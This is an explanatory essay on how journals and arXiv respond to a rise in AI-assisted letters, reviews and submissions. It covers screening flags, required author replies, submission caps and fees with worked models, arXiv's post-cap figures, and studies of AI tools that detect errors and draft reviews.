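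Shorter deadlines and lower word limits seem like poor tools against AI submissions. The New England Journal of Medicine received the ivermectin letter two days after publishing the trial, so even a one-week deadline would have allowed it, but would have excluded a statistician who wanted to rerun the analysis. A lower word limit wouldn't save editors much time either, since reading 250 words takes about a minute and they spend most of their time looking at the criticised article.

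### Sending every letter to reviewers

The World Journal of Surgical Oncology sends letters for full peer review, which gives the editor an opinion from someone other than the criticised authors. Pandey doesn't say how many letters the journal receives or rejects, so it isn't clear whether the journal prints so few because reviewers reject the bad ones or because authors have stopped sending them.

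Peer review would be a lot of work for the editor of a journal that receives many letters. With 200 letters a month, two reviewers for each letter and 4.5 invitations needed to get each review, the editor would have to send 1,800 invitations a month. Rejecting nine in ten letters before review would reduce that to 180.

The measure therefore depends on the editor's initial screening, which LLMs have made less reliable. Review also delays good letters, and a doctor deciding whether to act on a new trial needs to know its flaws soon.

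### Requiring a reply from the criticised authors

Pandey wants every journal to print a critical letter only with a response from the original authors. The Clinical Journal of Oncology Nursing, for example, already sends any letter that questions one of its articles to the article's author automatically, though it presents this as collegial exchange, not as a defence against AI.

Pandey argues that opportunists are far less likely to send a generic letter if the people who ran the study will answer it in the same issue. That should deter anyone who cares about their reputation in the field. But someone who writes about 58 topics has little reputation to lose in any of them, and a hiring committee that counts PubMed entries won't read the reply. Required replies might deter a nervous junior researcher with a good point more than they deter a mass producer.

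The greater benefit is probably that the people who know the study best see the letter before publication. Chaccour and Rudd saw the ivermectin letter this way, and the New England Journal of Medicine didn't publish it. Editors still have to judge the reply themselves, because authors rarely concede.

The amount of work this makes for authors depends on when they get the letter. In the earlier invented example, the editor forwarded only one in ten of the extra letters, and the criticised authors spent 108 hours a month replying. Pandey proposes that submission software should automatically invite the original authors to reply as soon as someone uploads a letter. If they answered every extra letter with the same care, they would spend 1,080 hours a month, mostly on letters that an editor would have rejected.

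Authors may feel they can't ignore even a bad letter. Maier points out that Nature links a published Matters Arising exchange to the original article, so a hiring committee that looks up a young researcher's paper can find the challenge too. An editor should reject obviously bad letters before asking anyone to reply.

A strict version of Pandey's rule would also let authors block criticism by not replying. COPE avoids this problem by advising journals to print a valid letter even without a reply.

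### What Pandey proposes for screening letters

The World Journal of Surgical Oncology reviews every letter. It also links each one to its target article by hand, because its submission software can't do so. The other measures in Pandey's June 2026 editorial are proposals, and the editorial reports no trial of them.

The main proposal is for the submission system to read the corresponding author's ORCID record and automatically flag the letter to the editor if that person has published ten or more letters in a year. The editor would then check whether the letter addresses details of the study or makes complaints that would fit any paper. Pandey says editors should dismiss the flag if the letter engages closely with the full text, reanalyses data or comes from someone with training in the field.

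This flag identifies different people from Pandey's definition of abnormal letter writing, which combines the 5:1 ratio of letters to research papers with a count for the author's debut year. Someone who published three letters in their first year and 100 in their second would be flagged but would not meet the definition.

Ten letters a year is a reasonable threshold for flagging unusual behaviour. According to Science, the average letter writer in Chaccour's data published 1.34 a year, up from 1.16 two decades earlier. But the nearly 8,000 prolific newcomers in that study contributed to nearly 23,000 letters from 2023 to 2025, which is about three each over the whole period, or somewhat more if they often wrote together. The flag would miss most of them. That may be fine, because it's hard to argue that someone who writes three letters in three years is doing anything wrong.

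Pandey would also make authors declare that they had read the full paper, including its figures and supplementary data. This takes almost no effort, but dishonest authors can sign the declaration without reading anything, much as the PRiMER letter's authors attested that they hadn't used AI. The newcomer with more than 80 letters declared AI use on 13 of the 81 letters that Chaccour's team tested. An editor would learn more by asking which table or page the objection rests on, since the answer is easy to check.

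Another proposal would require critics to enter the target article's DOI when they upload a letter. The software would then link the two records, so databases would be less likely to misclassify the letter as original research. Editors could also see immediately when several people had sent similar criticisms of the same article. The requirement would do little to stop people from submitting, and journals would need their software suppliers to build it.

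### A busy statistician and a letter writer with fifty journals

Imagine a biostatistician who has published 40 research papers and writes 15 sound letters a year. Another author has two research papers and publishes 100 weak letters a year, spread evenly over 50 journals. The measures affect them very differently:

| Measure | The biostatistician | The author with 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the letters section | Can't publish the criticism there | Writes to other journals |
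| Peer review of every letter | Waits longer but probably gets in | Probably fails, if the journal can find reviewers |
| Publication only with a reply | Depends on the authors answering | Still gets a CV entry for each published letter |
| Flag at ten letters a year | Gets a flag, which the editor should dismiss | Gets a flag if the ORCID record is complete |
| Ratio above 5:1 | Passes | Exceeds it, at 50:1 |
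| Declaration of having read the paper | Signs truthfully | Can sign falsely |
| A quotation for every source | Supplies them quickly | Has to check sources for 100 letters |

Of the proposals, Pandey's demand for proof of expertise in the clinical area could be the worst for biostatisticians, whose expertise is in statistics and who might write about a heart trial one week and a cancer trial the next. An editor who applied the rule mechanically would reject their letters, but one who followed the whole editorial would probably let them through, because Pandey names biostatisticians among the people editors should protect.

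Retraction Watch's *An author has published 137 letters this year* (2026) describes someone who published 137 letters in 108 journals in the first nine months of 2026. Most of those journals must have published only one, so an editor who checked only their own journal's records would have seen nothing unusual. An anonymous professor in India drew attention to the author, and two journals are now investigating.

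The main advantage of a flag based on ORCID is that it would count letters across journals. But researchers manage their own ORCID records and can leave letters out. Letters still under review don't appear there either, so someone could send out 100 before the first one counted. An author close to the threshold could also let a co-author with a clean record submit the letter.

Searching PubMed for the author's name takes a minute and doesn't depend on what the author chose to list, although common names cause confusion. Checking 200 letters a month would take a little over three hours. Large publishers could do better by counting each author's submissions across all their journals, including those still waiting for a decision. A high count would have to lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection, because the biostatistician would have one too.

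### Stricter rules for reviews

Most journals that invite their reviews or ask for proposals first were already doing so before LLMs. One journal, Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology, introduced a ban because of AI. Seifert, Hartman and colleagues (2025) write in *Authors must follow the editorial guidelines* that the journal was among the first to rigorously retract suspected paper-mill articles and intends to be just as strict about malicious use of LLMs.

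The journal requires review authors to confirm that they used neither a paper mill nor AI, and it will swiftly retract a published review if the editor-in-chief learns that AI was involved. *A bibliometric study of the most-cited research articles and reviews*, which covers the same journal, explains why the policy is so strict. Newcomers rely on reviews to find their way into a field, so a review by someone who doesn't know the subject can waste years of laboratory work. Universities also treat reviews as evidence that a candidate for tenure or promotion is an authority.

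*Review Articles Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets, 2026) makes a similar point about arXiv's peer-review requirement, interpreting it as a response to papers that were no longer a reliable sign of authority. If an LLM can write a competent review for someone who has never worked in the field, a committee can't take the review as proof of that person's authority.

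The ban is a crude way to protect that signal. Taken literally, it would stop experts from using an LLM to polish their English, which the journal's publisher, Springer Nature, generally permits. It also depends on authors telling the truth, and the journal most wants to keep out those who would lie. Asking for a proposal and looking at the authors' earlier research would test expertise more directly. Editors could then still accept unsolicited ideas from people outside their usual pool of contributors, which is harder for invitation-only journals.

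For letters, invitations make little sense. An editor who chose the critics would lose the ones who had noticed something the editor hadn't.

### The missing before-and-after figures

As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have published figures on how many letters or reviews it received before and after changing how it handles them. *Symbolic scarcity and epistemic waste*, a March 2026 analysis of academic publishing, notes more generally that journals haven't released systematic data on what happens to manuscripts after screening. Organization Science has since published detailed figures on its editors' decisions, but these concern research articles and don't test any of the measures discussed here.

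CORR's counts for the first half of 2025, 43 letters and 21 flags, provide a baseline. Later counts would show whether submissions fell after the editors began asking for quotations. A fall alone wouldn't prove that the check worked, since people who mass-produce letters might have moved to other journals for other reasons. It would also help to know how many authors never answered the request and how many supplied quotations that held up when checked.

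Editors would also need to know how many good letters they had rejected. A specialist could read a random sample of the rejected letters without knowing who wrote them or whether a detector had flagged them. Reading 30 letters at 20 minutes each would take ten hours.

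## Do limits and fees on submissions reduce the load?

A submission cap only requires editors to count an author's manuscripts, not to judge whether they are good or whether an AI wrote them. A fee requires even less judgement from editors, because authors decide whether a manuscript is worth the money. Several journals and conferences adopted caps or fees in 2026, and it's too early to say whether either works. The only figure from after a cap took effect appears to be arXiv's submission total for October, which was a record.

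### Who has introduced a cap

Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit at most two new papers a month to arXiv, in any subject. Rejected papers count towards this limit, which 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, attributes to the time moderators spend on a submission whether or not they accept it. Revised versions of a posted paper don't count. A 2024 rule also limits each person to three active submissions at once.

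Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Before AI, writing papers took long enough that moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than everyone else. According to Gault (2026), arXiv now gets more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several articles.

The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (JPART) has a much tighter limit. It received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026, an increase its editors blame mainly on generative AI. Under the policy in JPART (2026), an author can submit three manuscripts in a calendar year, or only two if the editors desk-reject both. A manuscript counts for every listed author, so someone whose first two papers of the year are desk-rejected can't be listed on a third, in any author position.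 These limits apply from January 2027. For 2026, the limit is four manuscripts, or three if the editors desk-reject all three, including any submitted before the pilot began on 1 July.

Lawford describes several other caps. Transactions on Machine Learning Research, whose submissions had tripled in a year, introduced an annual quota for each author on 1 July 2026. Its editors had seen many people submit four to six papers within a week or two. The Accounting Review allows each author eight submissions in any 24 months, not counting revisions. The machine-learning conference ICLR has announced per-author limits for 2027. The Association for Computational Linguistics is considering limits for the first time in its history, according to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026).

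None of these caps seems to target letters, commentaries or reviews. At arXiv, review and position papers count toward the same limit of two submissions a month as research papers, and in computer science they must already have passed peer review. JPART's policy refers only to manuscripts, so a commentary would presumably count as one of an author's three submissions.

### What journals charge

California Management Review introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026 because of a sharp rise in manuscripts. According to Lawford, the journal already had submission caps but had found them insufficient.

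Authors pay a submission fee when they submit a paper, but an article-processing charge only if the journal publishes it. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited manuscripts and found that 113 (22.6%) charge for submission. The share is 68% among the top 50 journals and 2% among the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. Fourie collected most of the data with an automated search, and counted many journals as free only because the search found no mention of a fee.

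Most of these fees aren't a response to AI. Fourie matched 66 of the journals to a list from 2019, and only one of the 29 that were free then had introduced an ordinary fee by July 2026. Another 23 journals had raised an existing fee. Fourie counts a journal as charging only if every submission incurs a fee, so these 113 journals should also charge for comments and reviews. The census doesn't cover medicine, where letters are usually free to submit.

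Fees at this level probably deter few people. In a companion paper on peer review, Fourie estimates them at about 1% of what an acceptance is worth to an author. Under the simple rule for when to submit, such a fee raises the break-even chance of acceptance by one percentage point, so an author with a 5% chance would still pay it.

The 1% figure is uncertain. *The Price of Submission* points out that how much more people with top publications earn is the wrong measure here. Authors can usually publish a rejected paper elsewhere, so the prize is only the extra value of publishing in this journal rather than the next one. If that is a tenth of the full value of publishing, the same fee is 10% of the prize and would put off many more authors.

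### How a cap and a fee sort manuscripts

The main question about a cap is whether authors will use their limited slots for their best work. Lawford uses a simple model to compare a cap with a fee.

Suppose each author has ten finished manuscripts, each with a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Authors know how their own manuscripts rank. With no limit or fee, they submit all ten, and the average value of a submission is 0.50.

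Now suppose the journal allows two submissions per author. Authors choose their two best. On average, the best of ten such numbers is 10/11 and the second best is 9/11, so the average value of the submissions is about 0.864. In general, with M manuscripts and K slots, the average is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

If AI lets the same authors each write 20 manuscripts instead of ten, the journal still receives two from each author, and the average value of those submissions rises to 0.929. The average rises even if AI doesn't improve any single manuscript, because each author has more to choose from.

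With a fee, by contrast, authors submit every manuscript that is worth more to them than the fee. To cut the load to an average of two manuscripts per author, the journal has to set the fee so that only manuscripts with values above 0.8 are worth submitting. These values are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so they average 0.90.

That's slightly better than the cap, because a fee is more flexible. With a fee, an author with four manuscripts above 0.8 can submit all four and an author with none submits nothing, whereas both submit two under the cap.

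The fee loses this advantage if it deters some authors much more than others. Suppose half the authors have research budgets and submit everything above 0.65, while the other half pay out of their own pockets and submit only what is above 0.95. Authors in the first group submit 3.5 manuscripts each on average, and those in the second submit 0.5. The journal still gets two per author overall, but it gets many middling manuscripts from authors with research budgets and misses good ones from authors who pay the fee themselves.

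| Rule | Submissions per author | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or fee | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cap of two | 2 | 0.864 |
| Fee that all authors feel equally | 2 on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that half the authors feel more | 3.5 in one half, 0.5 in the other | 0.844 |

Lawford works out how unequal authors have to be for the cap to win. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee divided by its average. The cap gives at least as high an average value if the square of this number is at least

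K / ((M − K)(M + 1)).

With ten manuscripts and two slots, that is 2/88, so the coefficient only has to reach about 0.15. In the example with two groups, the coefficient is about 0.19. Real differences are probably much larger. A professor with a grant may not notice a $143 fee, but it could be a large part of a month's income for a doctoral student in a poor country.

This calculation assumes that both groups' manuscripts are equally good on average. A fee gives more of the journal's attention to authors who can easily afford it, so it would look better if those authors tend to write better papers than authors with little money, and worse if they tend to write weaker ones.

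### How a fee can shut some authors out

As manuscripts become easier to write, a journal has to raise its fee to keep the load the same, and eventually some authors stop submitting altogether. In Lawford's example, each author has 12 manuscripts, the journal can review an average of two per author, and half the authors are 1.5 times as sensitive to the fee as the rest. At the fee that keeps the load at two per author, the less sensitive half submit every manuscript with a quality above two-thirds, where 1 is perfect, which comes to four each. The cut-off for the other half is 1.5 times as high, or 1, so even a perfect manuscript would not be worth submitting.

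The average value of submissions is 0.833 under this fee and 0.885 under a cap of two. When each author has many more manuscripts, the two averages are almost equal because half the authors can then supply enough excellent papers, though the other half is still excluded.

Complete exclusion depends on the assumption that no manuscript is worth more than 1. Without that limit, the more sensitive authors would still occasionally submit an exceptional paper.

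Most of the discounts that Fourie found depend on the author's country. Of the 500 journals, 88 offer waivers to authors in low-income countries and only 18 have a student rate. A poorly funded student at a European university would usually have to pay the full fee.

### Do authors know which of their papers are good?

Under a cap, authors only need to know which of their papers are better than the others, not how good each one is. This helps because authors greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance. Lawford cites a study of the machine-learning conference ICML, which found that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

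Those authors had presumably read their own papers, but someone who has an LLM write ten papers in a weekend may have no idea which is best. In that case, the cap would still reduce the number of submissions, but the remaining ones would be no better on average. Authors may also choose the paper most likely to be accepted, even if another would be more useful. For example, they might submit a safe survey instead of a risky argument.

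arXiv's monthly limit also forces less choice than the model assumes. An author with ten papers can post two now and the rest over the next four months. The limit still allows 24 papers a year, compared with three at JPART, where an author with ten manuscripts really does have to leave most of them out.

### Where do the other manuscripts go?

A manuscript that an author doesn't send to one journal may go to another. Fourie models this as a chain of journals. If half the authors try again after each rejection, up to five journals, each manuscript is submitted 1.94 times on average. If all authors keep trying and no journal accepts the paper, it is submitted five times.

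A fee at one journal reduces the total amount of reviewing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reviewers. If they all submit to a similar journal instead, its reviewers do the work. The same is true of caps. A public administration scholar who has used their three submissions to JPART can send the fourth manuscript to a competitor.

Waiting also deters authors, because they can normally submit a paper to only one journal at a time. A journal that takes a year to decide therefore needs a lower fee than a fast one to deter the same number of authors. This is a problem for a journal that uses a fee to speed up its decisions, because faster decisions make submitting more attractive and let authors send rejected papers to the next journal sooner.

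A journal could also spend the fees on more reviewing. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), whose work Lawford cites, jointly derive the best fee and the best reviewing capacity when AI drives up submissions. Fourie shows how to calculate what the income would pay for. Suppose a journal charges $143, sends half its submissions to reviewers and gets three reports on each. The fee would then cover about $95 per report, since there would be an average of 1.5 reports per submission. Nobody knows how many more reports reviewers would write for that amount.

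Journals' own records could show whether fees reduce the total load. Fourie suggests comparing how many manuscripts arrive, how many go to reviewers, and where the rejected ones appear next, before and after a change in fees. California Management Review now has a start date that would make this comparison possible. It would be particularly useful to know how many of the manuscripts it no longer receives went to other management journals.

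### Why arXiv had a record month after its cap

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the last month before the cap, and 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is an increase of 4.4%. Submissions had been growing by an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years, so there is no obvious slowdown.

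The cap could still have reduced submissions. Suppose it stopped about 1,850 of the 44,000 submissions arXiv would otherwise have received in October. October would still have been a record. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether this happened, especially if October is usually busier than September.

The cap may also affect very few people. In mathematics, Nee and colleagues found that only 0.49% of active authors posted ten or more preprints from January to August 2026, when a limit of two a month would have allowed each of them 16. Some might still exceed the limit in a busy month. But if most of the growth comes from more people submitting one or two papers each, a limit per person can't do much about it. Lawford likewise points out that neither caps nor fees directly control the number of authors.

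Moderators could have less work even though total submissions rose by 1,789. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of moderators' time. If each of the 1,850 stopped papers would have taken 20 minutes to moderate, and each of the roughly 3,640 additional papers from everyone else took five minutes, moderators would have saved about 617 hours on the first group and spent about 303 more hours on the second.

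arXiv could settle much of this with data it already has. The most useful figure would be how many people submitted one, two, three or more papers in each month before and after the cap. If it had an effect, many people who used to submit four or five should now submit exactly two. arXiv could also check whether their co-authors suddenly started submitting more.

The number of rejections would also help show whether limits reduce the load. Data & Society describes a graph by Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, that shows the rejection rate rising from 2023 to September 2025. If authors are now choosing their best papers to submit, the rate should fall, along with the number of support tickets and the delays for other authors, which Dietterich says can last days or weeks.

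Without such figures, the monthly total mostly shows that moderators still have far too much to do. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) puts the number of moderators at about 300, which works out to roughly 140 submissions each in October. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, arXiv received 17,271 submissions, which would be about 58 each for 300 moderators.

JPART may provide better evidence, because its editors plan to track submissions, desk rejections and reviewers' workload, and to review the pilot in June 2027. The cap alone is unlikely to bring submissions back to their old level. At 119 a month, the journal would receive about 1,430 a year, compared with around 575 when its editors took over, so the cap would have to eliminate about 60% of them. That could happen only if many authors send far more than three a year, and JPART hasn't published how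 many do.

### Co-authors can get around a cap, or lose out from it

arXiv's cap applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them, and two could submit four. That would be enough to keep up the pace of some of the authors who posted at least four computer science surveys in a month.

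JPART closes this loophole by counting every manuscript for all of its authors. But suppose a professor supervises five doctoral students, each of whom writes one paper a year with the professor. Only three of them can submit to JPART. If the editors desk-reject the first two papers, the other three students still can't submit theirs unless they leave the professor's name off, even if they have never submitted to the journal before.

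A compromise would be to divide each paper among its authors when counting it against their quotas. Lawford thinks harmonic quotas, which Transactions on Machine Learning Research has adopted in a generalised form, may do better than either extreme. He also cites a proposal to base each author's share on their role in the paper. This would give authors a reason to misreport who did what, though it sounds fair.

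Prolific researchers mainly object that the limit has nothing to do with the quality of their work. Avasthi complains that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators have. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now move from one question to the next in days, so a limit of two papers a month could hold back real results. Some authors whom Times Higher Education describes as prolific also defend their output.

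Cutts replies that publishing isn't the same as progress, that slowing it down might be good, and that the third paper of the month can usually wait. An author in a hurry can post it on a personal website or another server, though it will be harder to find there. For most people, that inconvenience seems small compared with days or weeks of delay for everybody else.

Avasthi's objection is stronger for authors who produce several important results a month, and such authors may become more common as AI improves. arXiv could make exceptions for people whose earlier papers held up well, but moderators would then have to judge quality again, and newcomers would be allowed fewer submissions than established researchers, which a uniform cap avoids.

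### Would caps or fees work for letters?

A cap at a single journal would do little about authors who write to many. For example, the author who published 137 letters in 108 journals in nine months could still have published at least 108 of them even if every journal had accepted only one letter a year from each person.

Caps are much better at preventing what happened at Neurosurgical Review, where three authors published 69 comments in two months. Under JPART's rule, they could have submitted nine at most, and only three if they had all signed every comment. The editors wouldn't have needed a detector or a pause that also blocked other authors.

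A large publisher would have to count letters across all its journals to stop people who spread them among several. A limit on the number of letters would also restrict a statistician with 15 good ones. A limit on rejections, like the second part of JPART's rule, seems fairer. Suppose a publisher stops considering someone's letters after ten rejections in a year. An author whose letters succeed 30% of the time would reach the limit after about 14 submissions on average. The statistician, with a 50% success rate, could send all 15 and expect seven or eight rejections. Editors would have to exclude from the count any letters they rejected only for lack of space.

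Fees don't have this weakness if most journals charge them, because someone who sends 280 letters pays for each one. At $20 a letter, that would be $5,600, compared with $300 for the statistician. The fee would have to be due on submission, because if authors paid only for published letters, hopeless letters would be free to send and editors would still have to read them.

Authors can't easily avoid the fee by sending the same letter elsewhere, but someone who only wants a publication can use an LLM to criticise a different trial in a journal that doesn't charge.

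The bigger problem is that, as Fourie notes, a fee selects the people who personally gain most from an acceptance, not necessarily those with the best work. In the earlier invented example, where writing a letter by hand took eight hours, restoring the old 20% break-even chance would take a fee worth nearly eight hours of work. Someone who needs a publication for their CV might still pay that for a letter with a good chance of acceptance, but a doctor who has found an error in a trial and whose career won't benefit from pointing it out probably wouldn't.

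## Should editors judge a submission by its content or by how it was written?

A fee can deter people from submitting letters, but editors still have to decide what should count against the letters they receive. Suppose an AI writes a letter that correctly identifies an error in a trial. Some editors would reject it because an AI wrote it, some would accept it if a person takes responsibility for it, and some wouldn't care who or what wrote it.

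### What each position assumes

The strictest position is that people should write letters and reviews themselves. Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology bans AI from its reviews, and the anaesthesia editors in De Cassai's survey wouldn't let an LLM draft even a section of a manuscript. In *Letters to the editor generated by AI in neuroscience*, Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2025) respond to the retractions at Neurosurgical Review by urging neuroethicists to intervene against low-quality and AI-generated work, which they treat as a single issue.

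This position assumes that a letter is worth reading because someone competent has thought about the paper. Morley and colleagues point out that all papers have flaws, so finding one adds little. They value a careful human critique that identifies a flaw the authors didn't disclose and readers wouldn't easily see. Writing also teaches the writer. Daly and Teixeira da Silva (2025), in *Letter Writing to Promote Philosophical Reflection About Medicine*, recommend letter-writing workshops for medical students, who would learn much less if a chatbot wrote the letters for them.

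But the same article's main example of a bad letter dates from 2012. The letter contained the false claim that cysticercosis, a parasitic infection, doesn't spread directly from person to person. People catch it by swallowing tapeworm eggs from human faeces. No LLM was involved, so a ban on AI wouldn't have stopped the letter. Daly and Teixeira da Silva want editors to desk-reject letters that lack rigor, readability or relevance, and editors can apply those tests without knowing how a letter was written.

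A more permissive position is that authors may use AI if they take responsibility for the result. Wattanapisit, Wattanapisit and Mallen (2026) take this position in *Affirming generative artificial intelligence as a co-pilot, not a co-author* and welcome a marked fall in invented information from newer versions of ChatGPT. The position assumes that authors can and will check what the AI wrote.

Two medical articles from 2026 relied on AI to different degrees. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* was written by its authors, who then had Claude and ChatGPT criticise it over six rounds. They say they checked every suggested correction against the original studies. An AI helped draft the whole of *The Fluoroscopy Paradox*, a narrative review about radiation in spine surgery. Its authors say they verified everything, but they also mention correcting author lists, page ranges and DOIs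 after the journal's editors asked about the references. Authors' assurances that they have checked their work are apparently more reliable when editors test them.

The third position is that only quality matters. Munger, who reported AI-written papers to editors and saw them do nothing, argues that editors should reject bad AI-written articles because they are bad. Kostakos (2026) goes further in *Ignore the Writing*, arguing that reviewers should mostly disregard the prose because polish is no longer a sign of good research. This position assumes that editors can tell good work from bad without spending too long on it.

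### Three letters to test the positions

Suppose a statistician asks an LLM to look for errors in a trial, and it finds that the number of patients in a table doesn't match the text. She checks the appendix, confirms the mistake and shows that it changes the main result. If she then has the LLM write her letter to the journal, an editor who bans AI-written letters would reject it, and doctors would go on relying on the wrong result. Rewriting the letter in her own words would get around the ban but wouldn't make the letter any more useful.

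Software developers face the same choice with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. In a 2026 blog post, *ignore the slop*, he explains why he can't disregard reports just because people used AI to find the flaws. A real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. A real error in a trial also seems to matter however someone found it.

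Suppose someone pastes a trial report into a chatbot and submits the resulting letter without checking it. A ban would exclude the letter, at least if the author is honest, and so would a rule that authors must answer for what they send. An editor who judges only content has to find out whether the letter is right. I see no good reason to keep a correct letter from readers, but if one in five such letters is right and each takes 20 minutes to assess, the editor spends 100 minutes per correct letter on checking that the senders could have done themselves.

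Judging content alone is a good rule for deciding what to publish, but it doesn't settle which submissions an editor should have to read. An editor can fairly turn away a letter if its author can't show that they checked it, without claiming it is wrong.

Suppose a Brazilian cardiologist finds a flaw in a trial, drafts a letter in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English. All the ideas are hers. A complete ban on LLMs would exclude her letter but let a richer colleague hire a human translator. Daly and Teixeira da Silva suggest that journals that want a paper for its scientific claims provide language help and acknowledge it. That would work, but a small journal may not have the money.

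Allowing AI only for language doesn't settle her case either. Matsubara notes that many journals permit AI to improve readability, which might mean changing 1% of a draft or 80%. These edits can also change the meaning. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2026) lists distorted descriptions of risk and missing groups of patients among the errors AI can introduce. It considers readability edits unlikely to cause major problems for experienced authors who verify the text, but warns that less experienced authors may rely too much on AI. The cardiologist could have another model translate the English back into Portuguese, then check the translation for claims she didn't make.

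In all three cases, whether a competent person checked the claims matters more than who wrote the sentences. CORR's request for supporting quotations comes close to testing this, but an AI-text detector doesn't test it.

### Can AI find real errors in published papers?

AI-written criticism doesn't have to be poor. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. The tool splits a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, then combines the results and searches the web for signs of invented papers or theorems. It found 26 of the errors, while a single request to its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16.

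That test measured how many known errors the tool caught, but not how many false alarms it raised. Google also gave authors access to an earlier version before they submitted to two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. Of the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found problems in their theory that took over an hour to fix. More than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said that most or all of it was factually grounded. The authors could spot the bad comments because they knew their own papers better than an editor can in 20 minutes.

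Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, for about 30 cents a paper. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needs. In one paper, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged either omission, though a careful reviewer should.

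GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and roughly seven of those 51 matched planted errors. Litvak didn't check the rest, so some may have been valid criticisms of the original papers. An expert could still find the list very useful, but someone who picked three comments at random and turned them into letters would risk submitting invalid criticisms.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides the best figure for false alarms. It used a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they reviewed, or 83%. These were objective mistakes, which are easier to confirm than a complaint about interpretation. Weaker models seem far less discriminating. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, reported "clear errors" in almost every article from eight journals.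 A manual check of some of the errors reported by the three models tested found that some were wrong and others trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

So an expert with a good model can probably find more real errors than an expert without one. There is much less evidence about whether AI can write a good letter from those errors. *Can artificial intelligence create human touch in medical writing?* (Matsubara, 2026) describes a pilot that compared one human letter with one by ChatGPT. Five of eight reviewers preferred the human letter, but the sample is far too small to settle the question.

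### Can AI write a good review article?

The evidence on reviews is mixed. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from 105 people who had experience of writing papers on AI. The judges compared pairs of reviews on subjects they knew, without being told who or what had written them. In the 904 comparisons where one review was by a human, the other was by an AI and the judge picked a winner, the AI review won 208 times (23%).

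GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall, did much better on some criteria than others. The study rates the drafts on an Elo scale, like chess players. GPT-5.2 was only 29 points behind the human drafts on whether citations supported the claims, which by the usual formula means winning about 46% of the time. It was 180 points behind on whether the structure organised the field in a way that helps researchers, which means winning about 26% of the time.

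*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its system groups related papers, compares them and uses a coding agent to recover technical details. Experts preferred the system's surveys to human-written ones 83.3% of the time for overall quality. The developers tested their own system, but the system may also be better than the ones Zhao and colleagues tried. Two of those were built for writing reviews, and both still ranked below the human drafts.

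*Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (2026) found that eye-care texts written by humans were more accurate, thorough and well organised than those written by AI. It used only four prompts and some old models, including ChatGPT 4.0. One specialised tool, OpenEvidence, got all 24 of its citations right.

Correct citations don't guarantee a correct review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns about a confident synthesis that combines several papers into a claim none of them makes. Every reference would exist, and an editor who checked them one at a time might miss the problem. People write reviews like this too. But the survey also says that no widely used review generator certifies that its references are neither invented nor misattributed, so the author still has to read the papers.

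### Why better letters could mean more work

If AI criticism improves, editors will see fewer absurd letters but may not have less work. Stenberg's experience with curl is a useful precedent. The project closed its reward scheme for security reports on 1 February 2026 because of AI-written junk. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk then stopped being a problem, and that 15–16% of reports now describe confirmed vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly higher than before AI. Many of the others identify ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and detailed duplicates had become common. In a later post, *The pressure*, he says he spends almost all his days working through security reports.

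The same could happen with letters. In the earlier invented example, a journal received 180 extra letters a month and forwarded 18 to the criticised authors, who spent 108 hours replying. If better models made half of the letters plausible enough to forward, the replies would take 540 hours. The editor could also reject fewer letters quickly, because fewer would be obviously bad.

Letters may be harder to handle than bug reports. A good bug report now often includes a small program that triggers the fault, so developers can see that it's real. A letter about an arithmetic error is nearly as easy to check, but a letter arguing that a trial used the wrong comparison group is harder to check, no matter how good the model that wrote it.

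There is also plenty to criticise in published papers. The checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. If 83% of these were real, the papers averaged about five real mistakes each, most of which probably don't deserve a letter.

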